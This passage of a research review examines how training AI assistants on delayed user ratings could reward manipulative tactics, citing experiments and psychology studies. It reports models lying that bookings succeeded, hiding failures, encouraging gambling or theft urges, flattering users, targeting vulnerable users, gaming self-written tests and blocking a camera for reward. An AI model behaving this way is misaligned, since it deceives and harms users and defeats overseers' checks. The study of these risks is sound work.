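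*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each reply in an emotional support conversation two kinds of credit. The first is for immediate progress towards meeting the simulated user's needs, as judged by another language model. The second adds up progress over the rest of the conversation, with later turns counting less. A reply that upsets the user now but helps five turns later can therefore still earn credit. An assistant would need this kind of delayed credit to learn to lower users' expectations early so that they rate later replies more highly.

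The comparison method, GRPO, used the same judgements but added them into one total per conversation. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the EMPA benchmark from 15.7 to 28.2. Using both kinds of credit raised the score to 58.2, and a third method that credited only immediate progress raised it to 50.3. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying which replies helped immediately, and credit for delayed effects added a smaller part. The delayed credit fades by 5% per turn, so an effect 50 turns later counts for only about 8% of its size, which is enough for one long conversation but hardly for a month. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such frequent feedback is hard to obtain outside a simulator.

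Real users do provide something similar in their next message. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and operate tools, such as a booking system. The agent's preceding stretch of work earned extra credit when the user confirmed something or supplied what the agent had asked for, and lost credit when the user challenged it or asked for clarification. The agents also received a reward at the end if the database was in the right state.

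Across nine sets of tasks, average success rose by 5.91 percentage points for the smaller model and 10.22 for the larger one, compared with the final reward alone. Success rose most in telecom support, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. In a separate test with the smaller model, the researchers attached each reaction to the wrong stretch of work or replaced it with a random one. Either change removed the gain, so both the timing and content of the reactions mattered.

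The simulator labelled its own reactions, which real users don't do, but a program could infer the labels from their messages. Training an ordinary assistant on those labels would make single-reply levers easier to learn. Dana replies "great, thanks" when the assistant confirms an application that never went through, and she is more likely to challenge a correction than a compliment. In the experiments, the check on the database limited the damage, but many of Dana's conversations have no such check. The method doesn't credit earlier replies for later reactions, so it would teach a sequence lever only if users welcomed every step.

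### Sales conversations

Selling is a useful comparison because the outcome arrives late and depends on persuasion. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained sales agents with simulated customers in conversations of about ten turns. Fixed rules scored each message for things like repetition and tone, while a sale and compliance with regulations counted at the end. When all the rewards were added together, the large and variable reward for a sale drowned out the small ones for individual messages. The researchers therefore scaled the credit for individual messages and the credit for the final outcome separately before combining them.

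The agents made a sale in 24.44% of conversations, compared with 22.88% for GRPO and 22.23% before reinforcement learning. Agents trained only on single turns made a sale in 21.64%, which suggests that learning over whole conversations helped. The separate scaling accounted for little of the gain over GRPO, since the rate was still 24.13% without it, but it kept the messages compliant and less repetitive.

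Elicited commitment is close to an old sales technique in which the seller collects small agreements before asking for a large one. A reward at the end of a ten-turn conversation could plausibly teach it, but this method credits every message equally with the final reward, so it can't single out the small agreement that made the difference. Over a month of conversations, the same factor of $K$ would apply as before.

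### Turning a late label into an immediate score

A company can also train a reward model on late labels and use it to score new replies immediately. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent more messages afterwards. The chatbot then drafted several replies and showed the one with the best predicted label. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

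*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) makes a similar substitution in a recommender system, using predictions of what a user will do after opening an item as a proxy for whether they will return later.

Irvine and colleagues didn't train on retention. Measuring it meant keeping each group of users on the same chatbot for up to 30 days, which they describe as challenging and expensive, and Meta has also found retention hard to model. They did use it to compare whole systems, which avoids credit assignment. If half of an assistant's users get a version whose habits raise the monthly rating by 0.2, fewer than 800 monthly ratings are enough to detect the difference. This works even for a sequence of steps that raises ratings only when complete, but one of the versions must already perform the sequence.

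Slingshot AI did include whether users return in the score for Ash, its mental health support chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of user behaviour after a given reply. Some concern the next few messages, such as whether the user agrees with the chatbot or reports an insight. Others concern whether the user comes back within a certain number of days. The developers score a candidate reply by taking a weighted sum of these predictions.

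Predicted returns alone hardly distinguished one candidate reply from another. The chosen reply's typical advantage was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a combination of 26 signals. A sum of many predictions naturally varies more than a single one, but in conversations with simulated users, choosing replies by predicted returns also raised a second model's forecast of retention by less than half as much as choosing by the combination did.

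Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the combination's gain in predicted retention. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, since users in those conversations also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding signs of therapeutic progress left predicted retention nearly unchanged. The most effective lever therefore works within one message, even though the search was for something that would bring people back days later.

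The company trained its released version on the combined score, which also penalises some unwanted behaviour, and a live test confirmed that more users returned. When the researchers instead ran full reinforcement learning on the same score, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content. The extra length resembles visible effort, but it may just be a side effect of the training method.

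A reward model still has to learn from late ratings, but only once. An assistant trained with it could then learn any single-reply lever from a monthly survey. It could also learn the early steps of a sequence lever if those steps visibly predict a good survey answer later, as confiding might for attachment. An early step that raises ratings only in rare combinations will barely affect the reward model's predictions, because its average effect on ratings is small, which is also why its reward gap was small.

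### Training only on immediate approval

*MONA* is named after its training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action earns only its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training never passes the actual later rewards back to earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning creates one at every step.

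The method is meant to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high reward. In the loan task, the model trained with this method got the best score possible without using nationality. In another task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its final reward depended on passing its own tests. After ordinary training, it wrote one trivial test ten times and a program that returned a fixed answer. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but much better on hidden ones. Both versions had tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training rewarded the first step for what it made possible in the second.

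A third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between training methods. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under the new method. The paper also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The paper attributes the low rate to too little training rather than to a new form of cheating.

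With immediate approval, Dana's assistant would no longer be rewarded for warning her about the deposit merely to make a later success look better. The single-reply levers would remain, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot fix sycophancy. The assistant could also still gain from asking her to "tap the heart", or from building attachment if each small step towards it wins approval at the time. A model that already follows a manipulative script could continue to do so, because the method removes an incentive but doesn't forbid the behaviour.

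The approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based it on the later decision of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden references to nationality returned. A reward model that predicts Dana's answer in April has a similar weakness. It scores replies immediately, but it was trained on outcomes, so it can reward a first step for its later effect on the rating.

Late ratings let Dana check the lease advice against the landlord's reply, but they also give the assistant weeks to influence what she counts as a good result.

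## Psychology experiments on how far each lever raises a rating

The calculations so far assumed that a lever raises ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, but real effects may be much larger or smaller. Psychologists have studied several of the levers, although many of their participants rated pain, films or holidays rather than an AI assistant, and most gave their ratings within minutes. It is often unknown whether an effect lasts until a late survey.

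### Warm endings

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it took. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this with 32 students. In one trial, the students held a hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most still found the extra 30 seconds unpleasant.

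The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell at the end, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students remembered the longer trial as less uncomfortable overall, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an experience correlated with the later overall judgement at 0.58, while duration had almost no effect. The average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. Good endings often belong to experiences that were good throughout, so the correlation doesn't measure how much an assistant would raise its rating by improving only the ending, such as by closing every chat with "I'm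 rooting for you!"

An experiment that changes only the ending avoids this problem. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) redesigned the last page of a word-learning app with different colours and human-like graphics. Judging by the reported effect size, this raised users' ratings of the experience by about one standard deviation. However, each of the four groups had only 14 students, who spent a few minutes on eight words and rated the task straight afterwards. The new ending raised ratings less when the researchers had already improved an earlier page, so the effects of these changes don't simply add up.

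The peak-end rule does worse with longer or more varied experiences. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) had 401 people do mental arithmetic and rate their discomfort every minute. The discomfort they later remembered correlated at 0.86 with their average rating, 0.84 with the peak and 0.76 with the end. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with both happy and violent scenes, and the average was again a better predictor than the peak or the end. In *A test of the peak-end rule with extended autobiographical events*, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) collected daily text messages from 49 students on holiday. Several summaries of those messages predicted how happy the students later said the holiday had been, and the peak-end rule was not clearly better than the others.

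When people rate a whole day, its ending seems to matter very little. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes research in three national samples where people largely ignored how the day ended, and the average of its moments, weighted by their length, best predicted their rating.

### A goodbye after a month

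Dana's survey covers a month. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people several times a day for four weeks how happy they felt, then asked for an overall judgement. For the 411 people who rated the statement "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy", happiness at the last recorded moment correlated with the answer at 0.43. Once the researchers took each person's average into account, a last moment that was happier by one standard deviation went with an answer only 0.10 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.47 for the average.

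The last week as a whole had a weight of 0.20, so a good final week may raise a monthly rating more than a good final minute. The weights also depended on how the question was worded. When people estimated the average of their own earlier answers, the last moment had no detectable weight. When they rated the statement "In general, I feel happy", the best and last moments each had a weight of about 0.13. A company could therefore weaken this lever by rewording its survey.

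Suppose a warm goodbye improves Dana's last moment with the assistant by half a standard deviation. With a weight of 0.10, it would raise her monthly rating by 0.05 standard deviations. At a base rate of 10%, training would need about 35,000 rated months to detect this if the model could tell which conversation was the last, and about 1.7 million if it could not. The weight comes from ratings of happiness and may not carry over to ratings of an assistant, but these estimates suggest that a monthly survey rewards warm goodbyes only weakly.

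The delay before the survey also matters. *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which people relied on peaks and ends only when they gave their judgement soon enough, and the researchers put the cutoff between three and seven weeks. According to Strijbosch and colleagues, the experiences were holidays, and peaks and ends predicted the judgement one day and three weeks afterwards, but not after seven weeks. Kahneman and colleagues mention a study of a painful medical examination in which the worst and last moments still predicted patients' judgements a month later.

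A warm ending therefore probably raises a rating given straight after a chat, but may not raise one given in a survey a month after the last chat. Dana's survey comes on 1 April, when her conversation of 31 March is still fresh. The goodbyes from early March are several weeks old by then, and many other conversations have followed them.

### Agreement and praise

The evidence for agreement is much more direct, because it comes from people talking to AI models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had been in the wrong and the forum decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

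The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that did one or the other.

In these live chats, people rated the approving model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the effect is about a third of a standard deviation. In the imagined conflicts, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points. Participants also trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But they became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, so the higher ratings did not reflect better help.

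A third of a standard deviation is well above the 0.2 assumed earlier, and the models already approved in about half of the cases where the user was in the wrong. With these figures, the sample-size formula gives only about 300 rated conversations. This is probably too low for ordinary use, because the experiments compared approval with outright disapproval, and an assistant that can disagree tactfully would probably lose less in ratings than the disapproving model did. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

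Cheng and colleagues also tested tone, which Shapira and colleagues had been unable to separate from agreement in their measurements of reward models. Some participants read replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no detectable effect of its own on ratings of quality, on trust or on willingness to return, but it did change how much approval increased people's trust in the model's integrity. ScienceAlert quotes Lee, one of the researchers, as saying that tone "made no difference", which is nearly right but leaves out this interaction. A friendly manner seems to gain little unless the assistant also takes the user's side, which is another reason to doubt that warm endings have a large effect.

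Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated the approving and disapproving replies as about equally objective, so they did not seem to notice a bias that they could have corrected for by giving lower ratings. Some described the approving model as "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI rated the reply lower, but approval influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

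### Attachment and shifted standards

Cheng and colleagues collected all their ratings straight after the conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, including one that followed a representative sample of the US population for three weeks. Over those weeks, people who used a sycophantic assistant became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, so the appeal of agreement evidently didn't wear off.

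When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice. This resembles a shifted standard, but it doesn't show that the assistant changed what people valued, because many may have wanted to feel understood from the start.

The evidence is better that participants changed how they judged other people. Those who used the sycophantic assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Friends, who sometimes disagree or are busy, may compare badly with an assistant that always understands. Or the relationships themselves may have got worse, because Cheng and colleagues found that people who are told they are right make less effort to repair a quarrel. In either case, Dana's assistant would look better by comparison without having become more helpful.

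Three weeks is close to the length of Dana's month. But these results are about where people go for advice and how they feel about their friends, and it isn't clear how well they predict survey answers. A user might rely heavily on an assistant and still tap no when asked whether that was good for them.

### Reminders, visible effort and hidden failure

The best evidence on reminders of past help comes from *MemUse*, a field study in which 40 people wrote to an AI diary called Luke for four months and rated every session from 1 to 7. Nine of them gave almost the same rating each time, which left little variation for a lever to explain. Excluding these nine and two others left 1,270 sessions.

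Luke referred to earlier conversations without being asked in 64 of the rated cases, for example by wishing someone a safe trip they had mentioned before. Ratings were no higher when the reference was accurate than when it was vague or mistaken. Users took up the topic in only 19 cases. When Luke greeted one user by asking about a child's day, the user replied by describing a serious fight with a spouse. In the eight cases where the reference clearly came at the wrong moment, ratings were about half a standard deviation below the user's own average.

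The result was different when users themselves brought up an earlier conversation. In 48 such sessions, ratings were 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke showed that it remembered. The difference came mainly from users giving lower ratings than normal when it didn't. Ratings were close to normal when it did, so remembering seems to prevent disappointment more than it delights users.

This is weak evidence about the lever. Luke mostly recalled events in the users' lives, whereas the lever is reminding users of the assistant's own successes. With only 64 cases, the study could also have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Users gave their ratings after each session, so the study doesn't show whether a reminder on 30 March would improve Dana's answer on 1 April. It might, because she would have the success in mind when she answered.

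The same study also bears on visible effort. The "effort heuristic" is people's habit of judging quality by the work that seems to have gone into something, such as the hours a painter spent on a picture. The "labour illusion" is a related effect in shops and online services, where customers can value a result more after watching the work being done. Luke's longer replies went with higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for how specific the replies were, but his slower replies did not.

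Neither finding settles whether a show of effort raises an AI assistant's ratings. A longer reply may contain more help, and Luke's delays averaged only about two to three seconds, with no display of work in progress. A proper test would have people rate identical answers with and without "I checked twelve sources", then ask for their ratings again weeks later. Training can easily make replies longer, as Slingshot AI discovered when its chatbot's replies doubled in length.

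Hiding a failure prevents the loss in ratings that admitting it would cause, rather than adding anything pleasant to the conversation. The 0.56 difference for failed memory gives a rough idea of how large this loss can be when users notice a fairly minor failure. The loss could be much larger for a job application that never went through.

Assistants sometimes cover up such failures. When the researchers gave the model behind Luke all the earlier conversations and reran 72 moments where users had referred to the past, it invented details in 17 and said in only two that it didn't remember. Users would probably catch many of these inventions because they know their own lives, but Dana has no similar knowledge to check the assistant against when it confirms an upload.

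A hidden failure helps the rating only until the user finds out. If the employer tells Dana on 20 March that no application arrived, she may give a lower rating in April than she would have given after an honest error message. An incorrect salary calculation that she never checks will not affect her rating. Late surveys therefore discourage only the hidden failures that users have discovered by then.

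### Lowered expectations

Experiments with gambling tasks have repeatedly found that people's happiness depends on the difference between what they get and what they expected. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbots in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. In their experiment, 334 people had short conversations with a chatbot about topics such as gratitude or depression, and 193 wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group was happier afterwards by roughly half a standard deviation, and the difference was largest for unhappy topics.

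To explain this, the researchers had a language model score the emotional tone of each message that participants wrote, from 0 for very negative to 10 for very positive. They compared the first message with a neutral score of 5 and used it as the expectation for later messages. The part of their model that predicts happiness can be written as

$$2.20\,(s_1 - 5) + 0.55\,(\bar{s}_{\text{mid}} - s_1) + 0.97\,(s_{\text{last}} - s_1)$$

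Here $s_1$ and $s_{\text{last}}$ are the scores of the first and last messages, and $\bar{s}_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the messages in between. The weight for the middle messages was not statistically significant.

Lowering expectations makes everything later look better by comparison, but a gloomier start also lowers predicted happiness directly. If the first message is one point gloomier and the others stay the same, the first term falls by 2.20 and the other two rise by 1.52 together. Predicted happiness therefore falls by 0.68, assuming that the three weights use the same units. Lowering expectations would raise predicted happiness only if relief also made the last message at least 0.7 points more positive than it would otherwise have been.

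This fits the earlier worry that a gloomy warning at first lowers a rating more than it raises it. But the experiment wasn't designed to test the lever. It didn't deliberately lower participants' expectations, and the scores describe the mood of their own messages, not their forecasts of a result. Participants also rated their happiness within minutes, whereas Dana's assistant could warn her about the deposit in the first week of March, and by April she might remember the rescue better than the gloom.

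### Elicited commitment

The earlier comparison with sales techniques is only an analogy, because agreeing to buy something is not the same as rating a service.

Asking people how they feel seems to change little. Kahneman and colleagues repeated their cold-water experiment without asking for ratings during the trials, and 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial, nearly the same share as before. In the four-week study by Scharbert and colleagues, frequent questions didn't keep people's memories accurate. Participants remembered being about a third of a standard deviation happier than they had reported at the time, and also considerably more anxious.

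The Friday question differs from these because it asks only about benefits. It could raise Dana's rating by keeping her best moments in memory until the survey. The four-week study suggests this effect would be small, because the best moment had almost no weight in people's answers about that period. The question could also work through her wish to be consistent with what she has already told the assistant, which none of these experiments measured.

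### Steering who rates and when

Changing who rates, or when, can raise the average rating without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a user's ratings follow a bell curve, and the assistant asks for feedback only after the half of their conversations that it expects them to rate highest. If it predicts perfectly, the average collected rating rises by 0.8 standard deviations, more than the experiments with conversations found for any other lever. If its predictions correlate with the ratings at only 0.3, the average still rises by about 0.24 standard deviations.

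Differences between users can have a similar effect. When Li, Yi and colleagues surveyed 324 patients at a clinic, those inclined to use a QR code gave much lower scores on every measure than the others, and the researchers could not explain why. Surveying only one of the two groups would have produced very different ratings of the clinic, depending on which group was chosen.

Whether training rewards such steering depends on how the company treats conversations without a rating. Meta's reward model counted a missing heart against a reply, so asking users to "tap the heart" after a good answer could earn reward directly. If a survey goes out on a fixed date, the assistant can't choose when users are asked, but it could still influence who responds, for instance by encouraging satisfied users to look out for the survey.

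### The levers compared

Surveying users later would probably reduce the effect of warm endings on ratings and expose some hidden failures. It would do less to reduce the effect of agreement, whose appeal lasted for three weeks, and it would give attachment more time to grow. In the table, SD stands for standard deviations of the rating.

| Lever | Effect on ratings | Does it last until a late survey? | Quality of the evidence |
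|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and praise | About 0.33 SD for approval over disapproval | Probably; the appeal lasted three weeks | Strong: large experiments with AI |
| Warm ending | About 1 SD in a word-learning app; last moment has a weight of 0.10 after four weeks | Weakly; may be gone within three to seven weeks | Many studies of people with mixed results; indirect for AI |
| Visible effort | Longer replies go with higher ratings, slower ones do not | Unknown | Correlations for AI; the effect of displayed work is known from people and shops |
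| Hidden failure | Perhaps 0.5 SD or more if the user would have noticed | Until the user finds out | Inferred from 48 sessions with AI |
| Reminders of past help | No visible gain; about −0.5 SD at the wrong moment | Unknown | Weak: 64 cases with AI, not about past successes |
| Lowered expectations | A small loss unless relief makes up for it | Unknown | Indirect: a model fitted to AI conversations |
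| Elicited commitment | Unknown | Unknown | An analogy with selling, not tested on AI ratings here |
| Attachment | Unknown, though reliance on the assistant grows | Grew over three weeks | Good experiment with AI, but reliance is not a rating |
| Shifted standard | Unknown, though satisfaction with other people falls | Appeared over three weeks | Same experiment, with more than one explanation |
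| Steering who rates and when | Up to 0.8 SD in the average | Choice of moment no, choice of users yes | Arithmetic, plus a clinic survey of people |

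## Training experiments with simulated users

Even if a method raises ratings in a psychology experiment, a model trained on ratings may never learn to use it. The direct way to find out is to train a model on ratings and see what it does. Each new version of the model requires thousands of fresh conversations, and teaching a model to mislead real people would raise ethical problems. Researchers therefore often use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person, reply to the assistant and rate it.

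### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues tried their thumbs-up training on four kinds of conversation, all of them short.

| Conversation | What the user brings | Assistant's turns | What became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | 1 | Encouraging the urge |
| Booking | A request for a flight, room, table or ticket, which a broken tool prevents | 2 | Lying about the booking, or steering the user away from it |
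| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | 2 | Leaving out the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | 1 | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the current model has new conversations with simulated users. A language model playing the user rates every reply from 1 to 10, and the average becomes the conversation's score. The best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. The current model then trains on both groups.

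The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. It behaved well almost everywhere, but it misbehaved in some of the advice conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. The researchers did not show it how to manipulate anyone, so it could discover harmful replies only through random sampling, which makes a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next.

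Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from work, one trained model called the plan "a clever one". Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they were three quarters of it.

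This is surprising, given how hard it was to teach models to say a film line they almost never produced. The researchers suggest that their method is good at picking up small differences between harmless replies that affect the rating. Replies to a gambler might first drop the warning, then sympathize a little with the dream of a big win, and only much later recommend another ticket. Each change could raise the rating a little, much as partial credit helped models learn the film line.

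### Which levers appeared

The model learned to raise its ratings by agreeing with simulated users in the therapy and political conversations, and by hiding failures in the booking conversations. Users couldn't see the booking tool and tended to give low ratings when the model admitted an error. Instead of admitting one, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or question whether the trip was a good idea, for example because of the weather in New York.

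The last of these lets the assistant hide a failure without saying anything false. If Dana's upload fails and the assistant persuades her that the job wasn't right for her anyway, she has no reason to ask about the application. A user falsely told that a flight is booked will find out at the airport, but a user persuaded to stay home may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

The advice conversations come closest to a sequence lever. The assistant's first message affected whether the user tried the risky activity. Simulated users who tried it enjoyed themselves, which could raise their ratings of the assistant's next message. Training labelled both messages in a successful conversation as good, so the first message received credit for the later rating. With only two messages, crediting them equally loses little information. The researchers acknowledge that harmful choices leading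 so reliably to good experiences is unrealistic.

Some of the learned behaviour also spread to other kinds of conversation. A model trained only on the advice conversations consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on booking conversations. An assistant might therefore learn to hide failures even when it is trained only on ratings of conversations in which nothing had failed.

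### Targeting two users in a hundred

It is unlikely that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to drink or steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Only the vulnerable users rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. The assistant saw notes about each user, similar to those in a chatbot's memory, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

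Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their urges while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change.

The notes didn't have to mention gullibility. In further runs, half of the users were vulnerable and the researchers changed the clues that distinguished them:

- When vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the vulnerable ones faster than it had from notes about their character. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.
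- When there were no notes and the opening messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.
- When both groups started with identical messages, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It could only tell them apart by what they wrote next.

As with the users who reward flattery and also write differently, a connection between a feature of the conversation and the reward was enough.

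The sample-size formula gives a rough estimate of how many conversations targeting would require outside a simulation. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, that the model can recognise them, and that it already uses the lever in 10% of its replies to them. If the lever raises their ratings by one standard deviation, about 87 rated conversations with vulnerable users are enough. That means about 4,400 rated conversations across all users, or 220,000 conversations in total if users rate 2% of them. If the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, the total rises to 5.4 million. A large company could easily reach either total.

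Learning was easier in the simulation than it would be with real users, because the simulated users rated every reply and their ratings contained very little noise. For each reply, the researchers averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of drawing a single rating from the simulated user.

### Longer conversations

Two turns are not enough to build attachment or to prepare a user for a survey. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps in exploratory runs, but training became so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two steps. They concluded that their method was not good enough at optimising over several steps, and expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

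This result is weak evidence about whether sequence levers can be learned, because the training itself broke down. If reliable training produced no such lever, that would be evidence that they are hard to find. The earlier calculation, in which ten messages need ten times as many ratings as one, assumes that training works.

More recent experiments have used better methods to train models over several turns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a counsellor. A reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists scored its replies. "Reward hacking" means raising such a score without improving the replies, or while making them worse. To detect it, the researchers compared the score with results from MindEval, a separate test in which another language model rates counselling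 conversations from 1 to 6.

At first, the model wrote only the next reply in an existing conversation. Its reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

In the multi-turn version, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of those replies. The reward model's input also included the earlier replies, so it could have given lower scores to a counsellor who repeated the same habits. The result was still similar. Quality improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising.

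The researchers could list the tricks because a second language model checked for them during training. Every five steps, it read a sample of replies and could propose a new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to score highly. This produced 20 penalties in the single-turn run and 13 in the multi-turn run. Both lists included penalties for asking several questions at once and for offering the patient a menu of options. The multi-turn list also included penalties for unearned praise, inflated praise of the patient's insight, and a ritual closing question, such as whether there was anything else to discuss.

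Several of these tricks resemble single-reply levers, and none resembles a sequence lever. However, the search could hardly have found a sequence lever, because the second model's instructions required every bad habit to be recognisable from one reply, and the program that applied the penalties checked each reply separately. If the counsellor had lowered a patient's expectations in its first reply and exceeded them in its fourth, each reply might have looked fine on its own. The simulated patient also gave no ratings, so the experiment tested what psychologists seem to prefer rather than what pleases a patient.

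Some of the tricks probably wouldn't work on people. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A model can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model as well as weaknesses of the people whose judgements the reward model predicts, but only exploiting the human weaknesses can inflate real ratings.

The penalties helped, and the counsellor's MindEval score ended at 3.80 with them. Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies, with and without the known tricks, to its training data. The counsellor then learned mostly different tricks, including praising how "useful" the patient's own observations were. Training a reward model against known tricks may therefore lead an assistant to learn new ones.

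Another experiment rewarded a model for the result of a whole conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had a model play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. They measured deception by how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs away from the facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the seller's success alone barely changed the model's score, from 0.42 to 0.44.

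This is only weak reassurance, because the seller didn't get better at selling either. Its task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, with large variation between conversations. Training that doesn't improve the result gives the model little chance to learn that deception would help. When the researchers rewarded honesty instead and used a different training method, deception fell to 0.11, so training over several turns can change how a model deceives or informs a listener.

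### A learned order of moves

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a sequence lever in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to persuade simulated people in areas such as healthcare and personal finance. Each person had a hidden reason to resist, such as a strong dislike of being pressured. Conversations lasted up to six turns in training and ten in testing.

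The trained model learned to proceed in clear stages, although nobody had instructed it to. About 80% of its opening messages included a question about the person's concerns. These questions then became rarer, and concrete plans and requests for a decision peaked in the middle of the conversation.

At least part of this order predates training on the task, because the untrained version also asked fewer questions as conversations went on. But it offered far fewer concrete plans and often failed to reach a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model with no training on the task, went through similar stages. Many models have probably learned these stages from text about selling and counselling, as with the warnings and rescues in novels.

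Rewarding progress during the conversation also helped. After each turn, the researchers asked a copy of the simulated person three questions, such as whether the persuader had understood their worries, and rewarded any improvement in the answers. A good opening question could therefore be rewarded immediately. Combined with a reward for the final result, this led to full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% when the reward covered only the final decision and the overall quality of the conversation. In that second version, all four attempts at a scenario increasingly often had the same outcome, which left no difference in outcome to learn from.

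Liu and colleagues rewarded agreement with a proposal rather than a high rating, and asking about someone's concerns is often good practice. But an assistant could use the same sequence for elicited commitment. It might ask Dana what had been bothering her, help a little, and then have her confirm that the conversation was useful. The experiment makes it plausible that training can teach such a sequence within one conversation when each step is rewarded. It doesn't test whether a single rating at the end of a month would be enough to teach it.

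### Older simulations of recommender systems

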